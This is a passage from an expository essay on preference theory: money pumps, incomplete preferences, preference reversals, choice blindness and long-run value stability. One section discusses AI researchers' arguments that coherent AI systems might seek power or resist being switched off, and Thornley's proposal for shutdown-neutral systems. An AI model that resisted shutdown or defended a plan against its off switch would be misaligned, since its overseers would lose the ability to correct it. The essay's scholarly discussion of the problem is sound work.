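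The rule does break separability, because whether Nora may swap B for A-minus depends on whether she ever had the chance of A. Gustafsson would call that lost chance a sunk cost. Someone who stays at a bad film because she paid for the ticket is making a mistake, since she wants to leave. Nora, however, has no preference between B and A-minus, and she uses her memory of A only to decide something that her preferences leave open. An argument about avoidable losses is also an odd way to defend separability, since Nora loses money only if she accepts separability. The money pump is therefore a good argument against cycles but a weak one against gaps.

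Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms (full transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem needs) all assume completeness, but his money pumps against cyclic preferences and against the man with the $3 million gamble do not. So someone who allows gaps in preferences but thinks those two patterns are acceptable still has to explain why.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

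AI researchers have used the same argument to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes people with circular preferences who waste time on taxi rides from city to city, and presents this as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems". Many researchers concluded that a sufficiently advanced system would maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would waste resources. Some inferred from this that it would seek power or resist being switched off.

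Thornley argued that none of the theorems these researchers cite supports this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and a similar one by Leonard Savage, describe which preferences a utility function can represent, and neither is about losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses from bets, but they constrain only a person's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem, from statistics, connects maximising expected utility with avoiding policies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

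One commenter on the post called its title "just straightforwardly wrong" and said that a critic would have to argue more compellingly against completeness. The theorems do exist, and we can learn a lot from them about agents whose preferences are already complete. But completeness is in dispute, and none of the theorems on Thornley's list shows that an agent that avoids losses must have complete preferences. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the AI researcher John Wentworth later took a more modest approach. He considered a world without chance, where each action fixes what happens next, and an agent that cares only about the state of that world at one final time. This makes it clearer what the agent could lose, but leaves out anything it might care about before then.

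Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences himself, but in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell explain why he changed his mind. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either, the same pattern as Nora's preferences among A, A-minus and B. They will never swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David does.

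They could do better with a contract. John agrees to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the chances so that the two kinds of swap happen equally often. Suppose that without the contract they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%, and the contract shifts ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni. They now get mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 50%, and both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

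The friends lose out because they refuse every swap they do not jointly prefer. A person with a gap can accept such swaps. Nora is free to swap law for music or to keep law, and if she follows Thornley's rule, she won't end up worse off by moving between options she cannot rank. The argument therefore applies to committees whose members have vetoes, and perhaps to people divided in a similar way, but not to everyone with gaps. Wentworth and Lorell also list weaknesses in their argument. For example, the friends ignore the future whenever they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and the contract may fail if they disagree about which pizzas are likely to come up.

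### Whether the rule completes an agent's preferences

An agent that follows the rule might still behave as if its preferences were complete. After Nora gives up A for B, she refuses A-minus, so an observer would think she prefers music to the worse legal job. In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth argued that the agent in effect completes its preferences at the start, when it picks a plan, and then acts like an ordinary maximiser.

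This is true of a single run of choices but not of everything she might do. If Nora had started with B and never had the chance of A, she might have accepted A-minus. No complete ranking fits both cases. If she were indifferent between B and A-minus, then, since she prefers A to A-minus, she would also prefer A to B, and she would not have given up A in the first case. Petersen's example is a mule that cannot rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay. Once it has set off, we can predict where it will end up, but not what it would do if it faced the same choice again.

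An observer who assumes that preferences are complete may misread this kind of behaviour. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who must choose between options she cannot rank will look irrational to an AI assistant, because she may reverse her choice when the same options come up again.

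As an agent turns down more options, the rule forbids more of them, so its freedom could shrink over time. Petersen proves that this does not happen if no new options appear. He also proves a weaker result for when new options do appear. If the options divide into groups, and each option is comparable to every option in its own group and to none outside it, then at least one option from each group always remains open. Human options probably do not divide this way. Nora cannot rank a good musical career against law, but she would choose law over a hopeless musical career, so music and law are not separate groups. The weaker result may therefore not apply to her, and a long enough series of offers might leave her with less freedom than it would guarantee.

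The answer matters to AI researchers because Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences, so that they are useful but have no reason to resist being switched off. Wentworth worries that a system might choose a plan that involves its off switch and then defend that plan. Petersen replies that the proposal depends on which plans the system is willing to choose between at the outset, and that Thornley adds further conditions to control what it does afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Thornley's and Petersen's work and propose tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but do not fit any utility function.

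### Values that change between trades

Suppose Ruth owns shares in a bean farm. At forty, she pays a broker $100 to swap them for shares in a cattle farm. At fifty, after her values have changed, she pays $100 to swap back. She now has her original shares and is $200 poorer, much like the candidate after meeting the dean. But Ruth's preferences were never circular, and each payment bought what she wanted at the time. Gustafsson's arguments do not apply to her, because he assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. Petersen's results depend on a similar assumption.

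Showing that Ruth's change of values was irrational requires three assumptions. The first is that only her final holdings count, which is reasonable when all the trades take place in one afternoon, but Ruth had ten years of owning the shares she wanted. The second is that she saw the change coming, since otherwise a broker who predicted it would merely have known more than she did. The third is that a loss spread over several years can reveal a fault even if Ruth was never at fault at any particular moment. Gustafsson rejects this third assumption, arguing that if a person's beliefs and preferences are in order but her series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices must be irrational too. If Ruth foresaw the change, buying the cattle shares might have been that choice, but the mistake would then be in her planning rather than in her change of values.

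Philosophers disagree about whether any argument of this kind can work. Isaac Levi held that the threat of a sure loss proves something only about the attitudes a person has at one time, and that arguments from losses over time have no force. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, disputes this.

A well-known argument of this kind concerns beliefs. If a person revises her degrees of belief by any rule other than conditionalisation, the standard rule for taking account of new evidence, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that guarantees she loses money. A similar argument about values would need a comparable rule for how Ruth's values at forty should develop into her values at fifty, and the four axioms do not provide one.

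## Preferences formed in the act of choosing

Money-pump arguments assume that the job candidate already has preferences among the contracts when the dean makes his offers. Many psychologists doubt that people usually do. They think people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that the result depends partly on how they are asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence for such constructed preferences and quotes a comparison with a baseball umpire who says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

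The claim that people construct preferences as they choose is about important, complicated or unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs, houses or surgical treatments. Nobody has to construct a preference for ten dollars over five. But if people do construct their preferences in the harder cases, there may be no single ranking for a utility function to represent.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

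In the 1960s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people focused mainly on the odds when choosing between gambles and on the sums of money when pricing them. They realised that someone might therefore choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. They tested this with pairs of bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

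In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each of six such pairs, without playing for real money. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but they put a higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. 127 of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. If they really preferred the safe bet, they should have asked more for it.

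Careless answers cannot explain this. Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, while the opposite mismatch occurred in 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that careless answers alone would have made the two mismatches equally common. The students were not indifferent either. They rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average was just as high when they went on to reverse their preference.

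Another 14 students played for real money after making each choice and setting each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The researchers then interviewed these eleven and urged them to make their answers consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only when they heard how someone could use their answers to keep taking money from them. The other two insisted that their answers expressed how they felt.

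Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safe one put a higher price on the long shot.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe these results mattered for economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they worked from a list of thirteen objections, one of which was that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid participants according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals remained. Other economists raised the payoffs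 or put the money on the desk in front of the participant, and still found many reversals.

A preference reversal could mean that someone's preferences run in a circle, or that choosing and pricing produce different rankings. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), separated these explanations by adding a cash option. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $7. She then chooses between $5 and each bet in turn. If she prefers the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, her choices run in a circle. If she prefers $5 to the long shot, her choices don't run in a circle, but she has turned down a bet she priced at $7.

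Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In nearly two thirds, the person had set too high a price on the long shot relative to her own choices. Slovic adds that the experiment shows only that the choice and the price disagree, not that the choice is her true preference and the price a mistake.

### How the question affects the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic think a person pricing a bet starts from the prize and adjusts down for the chance of losing. People usually adjust too little, so they overprice long shots more than nearly certain wins. When choosing between bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds and losses directly.

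A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize had no effect on which bet they chose. The size of the possible losses strongly affected their choices but not their prices. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

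Slovic and others later proposed that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as their answer. A price is in dollars, so people setting one give more weight to dollar amounts. In one of their tests, some prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, so the units seem to explain only part of the effect.

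People also reverse their preferences when no gamble is involved. Slovic describes an experiment about two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to go by whatever matters most, partly because that is easy to justify, but filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money. A government trying to learn how much the public would pay to save a life could get conflicting answers from the two methods.

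The other options available can have a similar effect. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), describe a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately thought better of the one with the clean record, but people who saw them side by side preferred the one with more jobs. People have trouble telling whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without another number to compare it with, whereas a conviction looks bad on its own.

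Wording also affects preferences. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even when the figures are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that asking people for their preferences influences how those preferences form, and extend the point to AI systems that interact with people.

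### Arbitrary starting points

If people construct a price from whatever number is at hand, even an irrelevant number should affect what they offer. Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. But more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they seemed to know which product they wanted more, even though they didn't know how much they wanted either.

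Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine, and has to say whether she would buy it for $25. Her preferences don't settle the question, but she has to answer, and she says yes. She remembers that answer and makes later ones fit it, so she will pay more than $25 for a better wine. Her answers form a consistent pattern, which an economist could easily mistake for preferences she had all along.

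To rule out the possibility that the students merely didn't know what the products were worth, the researchers played an unpleasant noise to 132 people and asked how much money they would want for hearing it again. Those who first considered an offer of 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, while those who first considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises. They set prices nine times, often hearing the noise again, and the gap between the groups did not shrink. With noises ten times as long and correspondingly higher payments, people with high social security numbers still asked for more than people with low ones, $5.76 against $3.55. But when they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding spoiled milk, their social security numbers made no difference to the ranking.

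When an anchor changes someone's price, it also changes how they rank some options, although that last result might suggest otherwise. Money is one of the options, so someone who would accept $4 to hear the noise after one anchor but refuse $4 after another has ranked the same two options differently.

Later experiments cast doubt on the size of the effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very weak anchoring effects for ordinary products and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The threefold difference in keyboard prices is therefore a poor guide to how easily irrelevant numbers influence people. Preference reversals are much better evidence that preferences are constructed, because sceptics tried hard to get rid of them and mostly failed.

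### Choices that go round in a circle

Amos Tversky reported the best-known evidence of circular choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5 to $4. From a larger group, he picked eight students who seemed prone to circular choices and had them choose between each pair of gambles twenty times. Most tended to take the bigger prize when the odds were close, but the better odds when they compared the two gambles at the ends of the series, where the difference in odds was too large to ignore.

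Tversky tested whether each student's most frequent choices formed a circle. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober object that this can happen even if the student's preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose she ranks three gambles A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Tuesday and C, A, B on Wednesday. Over the three days she prefers A to B twice, B to C twice and C to A twice.

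They therefore tested whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed choices. Such a mixture has to satisfy a condition for every three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

If someone's preferences vary but are always transitive, and they choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 60% of the time. Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the results fitted preferences of this kind.

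This is a good defence of transitivity, but it doesn't support the view that a person has one stable utility function, because the student in the example needs a different function each day. Her rankings might vary because she makes random slips from a stable underlying ranking, or because she constructs a new ranking each time. We can't tell which from the frequencies alone.

### Whether practice uncovers real preferences

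Plott later gave economists a way to accept many of these findings and still assume that preferences are stable. According to his 1996 discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, so psychologists who study only those answers will see a lot of inconsistency.

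The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from markets. Slovic reports that two groups of economists, including Grether and Cox (1996) in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, finally eliminated preference reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) describe their success more cautiously, as a reduction in reversals. They attribute the reversals to the way people have to respond, combined with random variation in choice. The hypothesis also fits the interviews in which nine of eleven students changed their answers, although the researchers had pressed them to do so.

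But people can become consistent without discovering a preference they already had. A trader who loses money whenever her price disagrees with her choice can stop the losses by changing either one. If she were discovering an existing preference, she should end up with the same one wherever she started. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having 53 students bid in small groups for payments to listen to the noise. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard it and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Over nine rounds, bids moved closer together within each group, but not between groups that had started from different anchors. The average payment was 59 cents after a high anchor and 8 cents after a low one. The students seem to have learned from one another's bids, which the same anchor had influenced.

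Nine rounds may not be enough practice, and the failed replications make this evidence weaker than it looks. Plott's hypothesis could well be right about things people buy every week, but it is less helpful for Nora, who will choose between law and music once or twice in her life and will never find out how the other career would have gone.

### Defending the opposite moral view

Judgments about prices and gambles may be unusually easy to influence, since few people have convictions about them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, studied moral opinions instead. Participants filled in a paper survey about general principles and about moral dilemmas then in the news. When they turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a slip of paper, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the state should be free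 to monitor email might now seem to have agreed that it should not. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

People often fail to notice when they are given something other than what they chose, which psychologists call choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the wrong face had. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya,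 Gupta and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment in Singapore, where participants missed 83.1% of the swaps at the time.

People notice more changes in some other tasks. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants gave ratings on a scale from "sympathetic" to "not sympathetic" and noticed 40.5% of the changes made to their ratings. They noticed 35% of the first changes and 47% of the third, so they may have become suspicious. An Argentine experiment, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), altered people's answers about their political opinions. People felt less confident about the altered answers even when they did not notice the change, and unlike voters in an earlier Swedish experiment, they did not change how they intended to vote. Some trace of the original opinion seems to have remained.

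Someone who sees a mark in her own handwriting has good reason to think it records her opinion, so failing to notice the reversal doesn't prove she had no opinion. But if she can argue just as well for either side, her arguments are weak evidence that she held the view she is defending before anyone asked.

She may also have had the same values throughout. A person who cares about both privacy and safety can argue for or against monitoring email without giving up either value. Likewise, people who filled in the missing number for the road-safety programmes presumably still cared about saving lives. Constructed preferences are therefore compatible with stable values. But if her values support either answer, they don't fix a single ranking, and how the question is asked may decide which answer she gives.

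None of these experiments tried to reverse a conviction that someone had lived by for years, such as Ruth's refusal to eat beef. Marking a survey takes a few seconds and commits a person to very little. The effects also may not last. Taya and colleagues found that people came to like the faces they had mistakenly defended, but the change lasted only minutes and was gone when the researchers retested them days and weeks later.

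## How stable values are when people are asked again

A preference that someone constructs during an experiment may be gone a week later. To learn which values last, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again after days or years. People often give different answers the second time, but that alone does not show that their values have changed.

### What a changed answer can mean

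Suppose 1,000 people say whether it is wrong to eat beef, and a year later 180 of them give the opposite answer. All 180 may have changed their minds, but we would expect the same result if nobody did and everyone had a 10% chance of misreporting their view each time, by misreading the question or ticking the wrong box. A person's two answers differ if she makes exactly one such mistake, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

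Asking a third time helps separate lasting changes of mind from slips. If the 180 people who switched all changed their minds for good, they will all repeat their new answer. If they all only slipped, about 90 will repeat it, because about half slipped the first time and will mostly repeat their second answer, while the rest slipped the second time and will mostly go back to their first. If 120 repeat the new answer, the simplest explanation is that 60 people changed their minds and 120 slipped, since all of the 60 and half of the 120 would keep the new answer. In general, the number of lasting changes is twice the number of people who kept their new answer, minus the number who switched (here, 2 × 120 − 180 = 60). This assumes that nobody really changes their mind twice.

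People might also choose partly at random between options they rank close together. The Bradley–Terry model, which researchers often use for this, gives each option a fixed score and makes the choice depend on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If a person's score for A is 3 higher than her score for B, she picks A about 95% of the time. If it is only 0.4 higher, she picks A about 60% of the time, so she has a 48% chance of answering differently when asked twice, even though her scores never change. Asking a third time cannot distinguish random choice from careless slips, because in both cases half of the people who switch answers switch back. But random choice should mostly affect close calls, while carelessness should affect easy questions too.

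### Over days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney when only one was available. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, years of life they stood to gain, number of children, past violent crimes and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 pairs, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in a different order each time so that people would not recognise them. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. The remaining four were harder, with two or four features favouring each patient.

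For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often participants departed from their own usual choice. The average ranged from about 6% to 20% and was lowest for the two easy pairs. Someone who chose by coin toss ten times would depart from their usual choice only about 38% of the time, because whichever patient came up more often counts as the usual one. A rate of 20% is therefore roughly halfway to choosing at random.

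Several of the same researchers had run a smaller version, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). It analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another, who answered such questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three uncontroversial pairs, but only 86–88% of the time on three controversial ones. Carelessness explains little of this inconsistency. When asked to confirm a choice, participants took it back less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one of the pairs.

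Participants were more consistent when their other answers implied a larger gap between the two patients' scores (a correlation of 0.43). That fits random choice between nearly equal options. It also fits preferential gaps, because participants had to pick a patient even if they had no ranking. So a person who keeps switching between two patients may have the same values throughout.

People are similarly unsteady about other moral questions. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave participants sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by letting or making others die. Participants rated whether the person should act, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. In a blog post of the same title, they report a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings. On average, 49% of participants moved at least slightly on the scale,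 but only 14% went from making a judgment to no longer making it, or the reverse. A study that counts every movement will therefore find much more instability than one that counts only such reversals.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to two general questionnaires about morality, although dilemmas are meant to be hard and so might be unusually unstable. It also found that reconsidering for reasons could not easily explain why people changed their judgments. This matters because, as the blog post points out, people seem to expect moral judgments, unlike tastes, to be stable.

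Keswani and colleagues also tested whether a participant's whole way of deciding had changed. They fitted a statistical model to her 60 answers from each session and used each model to choose between the patients in 10,000 new pairs. They then measured how much two of her models agreed beyond chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A participant's models can change even when she answers the six repeated pairs consistently, and can stay much the same when she doesn't.

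Sixty answers give only a rough picture of how someone decides, so two models of the same person will disagree somewhat even if the person never changes. To measure how much, Boerstler and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the pairs that participants had seen, always choosing the patient who had waited longer, breaking ties in favor of the one with more dependents, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these consistent choices agreed only 89% of the time, compared with 80% for models of the same real participant and 73% for models of two different people.

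Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall from 89% to 80% as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But their rule has no randomness, so a person who always gave the same weight to waiting time and dependents but sometimes chose at random between similar patients would also fall short of 89%. Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change, because they found that the agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, which random choices alone would not cause. The trend was weak, however, with a correlation of −0.12.

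They then split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few features and relied more and more on the most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features and came to use fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
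| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

The table shows that people change in different ways. It does not show that half the participants lacked settled views, because "unstable" here only means less stable than the typical participant. Participants who came to use fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired and looking for shortcuts, and their choices would look the same either way. Participants who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those who were unstable only on the repeated pairs, which suggests that they thought less about each case.

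This instability makes people harder to predict. The researchers trained a model on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. They also trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on everyone's answers together. The difference was only 5 points with that model, but it performed worse for every group.

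They also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. In three of four tests, the error rate for the least stable group rose as more questions went by. If these people had only been wavering around fixed views, the error rate would have been high from the start but would not have risen. Some of the change therefore seems to have lasted at least a few days, though growing fatigue might also explain the rise. Error rates can't determine whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference or the later one.

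Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. People who finish a long and repetitive survey may be more careful than those who give up, so the study may understate how much people waver. Those who completed all five sessions took about eight days on average, so the study provides little evidence about change over months. The participants were not doctors, and no patient's life depended on their answers. Someone who allocates kidneys for a living might have a more settled policy.

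### Over years

Sociologists have panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people every year or two. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used one to compare two accounts of how adults answer. Under "active updating", a person starts from her previous answer and adjusts it in light of whatever has happened since, and the adjustment lasts. Under "settled dispositions", she has a fixed baseline, and events push her away from it only for a while. As equations, with v for new influences and U for the baseline:

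active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

With three rounds of answers, the two accounts make different predictions. If people update, the second answer contains everything useful for predicting the third. If they have a fixed baseline, the first and second answers are equally useful. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

Here β measures how predictable the third answer is overall, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. A φ of 0.5 indicates fixed baselines, and a φ closer to 1 indicates lasting change.

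They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years. They found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the questions, and φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the 183. Errors in the answers also move φ towards 0.5, so a low value does not prove that nobody changed.

Kiley and Vaisey apply the same reasoning as the beef survey to 2,259 people who said whether abortion should be legal after a rape. Of these, 257 switched answers between the first and second interviews. With fixed baselines, about 129 of them should have kept the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed lasting change. But 18 is only the excess over the expected 129, which already includes half of the people who really changed. By the calculation above, the better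 estimate is 2 × 147 − 257, or 37 people, which is 1.6% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, the rate was below 1% for most questions and never above 5%, so the typical rate is low even when doubled.

Even a low two-year rate of change can add up. If everyone had a 1.6% chance of changing their mind about this question in each two-year period, about 8% would do so within a decade and 28% within forty years. A change like that of Ruth, who stopped eating beef at fifty, would then be uncommon but not rare. But four years of data cannot show whether the rate stays constant, and a few people may change repeatedly while most never do.

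A second test of the same questions favoured settled dispositions more strongly. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed the survey's three panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. Fixed baselines fitted better in 71% of them and updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every panel: whether people read a newspaper, go to bars and keep a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because someone who buys a gun has one at home until she gets rid of it, so her answer should change and stay changed.

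Vaisey and Kiley stress that a person's opinion can be settled even if she answers differently every time, as long as her answers keep returning to a fixed baseline. A single interview can therefore be a poor guide to a settled opinion.

Longer surveys find more lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used 428 measures from six panels in five countries, some of which ran for decades. He allowed each person's answers to drift in a straight line over time. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that a model with this drift best fitted 297 of the measures, while a model with fixed baselines best fitted 112. But the drift was slow, averaging only 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, where a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer is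 from the average.

Lersch criticized Kiley and Vaisey, but their findings are similar. They disagree mainly because both sides counted how many questions show any change at all. Edelmann and colleagues instead estimated the amount of change, using 609 questions from seven panels. For a typical question, stable differences between people accounted for 55–70% of the variation in answers, lasting change during the survey for 3–8%, and short-term fluctuation and error for the remaining 22–37%. When a person's answer changes between interviews, the change is therefore much more likely to be fluctuation or error than a lasting change of view.

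These shares depend on the assumption that people change gradually. If Ruth suddenly began to disapprove of eating beef on the day she turned fifty, a straight line would fit her answers badly, and the model would count part of her change as fluctuation. The shares also compare change with the differences that existed when the survey began, and some of those differences must come from people who had already changed their minds as adults.

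Many of these questions are about opinions, and an opinion can change while the values behind it stay the same. Of the questions Kiley and Vaisey tested, confidence in the executive branch of the federal government showed the most lasting change. Nearly all of that change came from the panel in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews. A voter who trusts presidents from her own party could have kept the same standard and still given a different answer.

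Psychologists have tried to measure values more directly, most of them using Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values. These fall into four groups: conservation (such as security and tradition), openness to change (such as independence and excitement), self-transcendence (concern for others) and self-enhancement (such as power and achievement). In these studies, stability can mean that a group's average rating stays the same or that people keep their order relative to one another. Suppose three people rate the importance of tradition at 2, 3 and 5, and ten years later at 3, 4 and 6. The average has risen by a point, but the three are in the same order, so the rank-order correlation is 1. If the later ratings were instead 5, 3 and 2, the correlation would be −1 because the order had reversed, but the average would be the same, so reporting only averages would hide the change.

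A correlation below 1 may also be due to measurement error, and here too a third survey helps distinguish error from real change. Suppose the correlation between consecutive surveys is 0.7. If people's values are fixed and the questionnaire is imprecise, the correlation between the first and third surveys will also be about 0.7. If the questionnaire is perfect and values drift, it will fall to about 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

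On average, older people care more about conservation and less about openness to change than younger people do. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) found this pattern among people aged 18 to 75. It also found that older people were higher on self-transcendence and lower on self-enhancement, though these differences were smaller. Within openness to change, the value people put on pleasure was steadily lower at older ages, while the value they put on independence and excitement stayed fairly level.

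Comparing people of different ages cannot show that anyone's values changed. As *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out, a seventy-year-old and a twenty-year-old have also lived through different events. The older person may have cared just as much about tradition when she was twenty. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that only a handful of studies have done so, mostly for three years or less.

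In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed two groups of Germans for much longer. They used surveys of highly educated peace activists over 18 years and of a representative sample over 26 years. In both groups, values kept developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. This is consistent with the opinion surveys and counts against the view that values are fixed in adulthood.

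### Over generations

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A society's moral views can evidently change greatly within a lifetime, which seems hard to reconcile with the fact that individual adults rarely change theirs.

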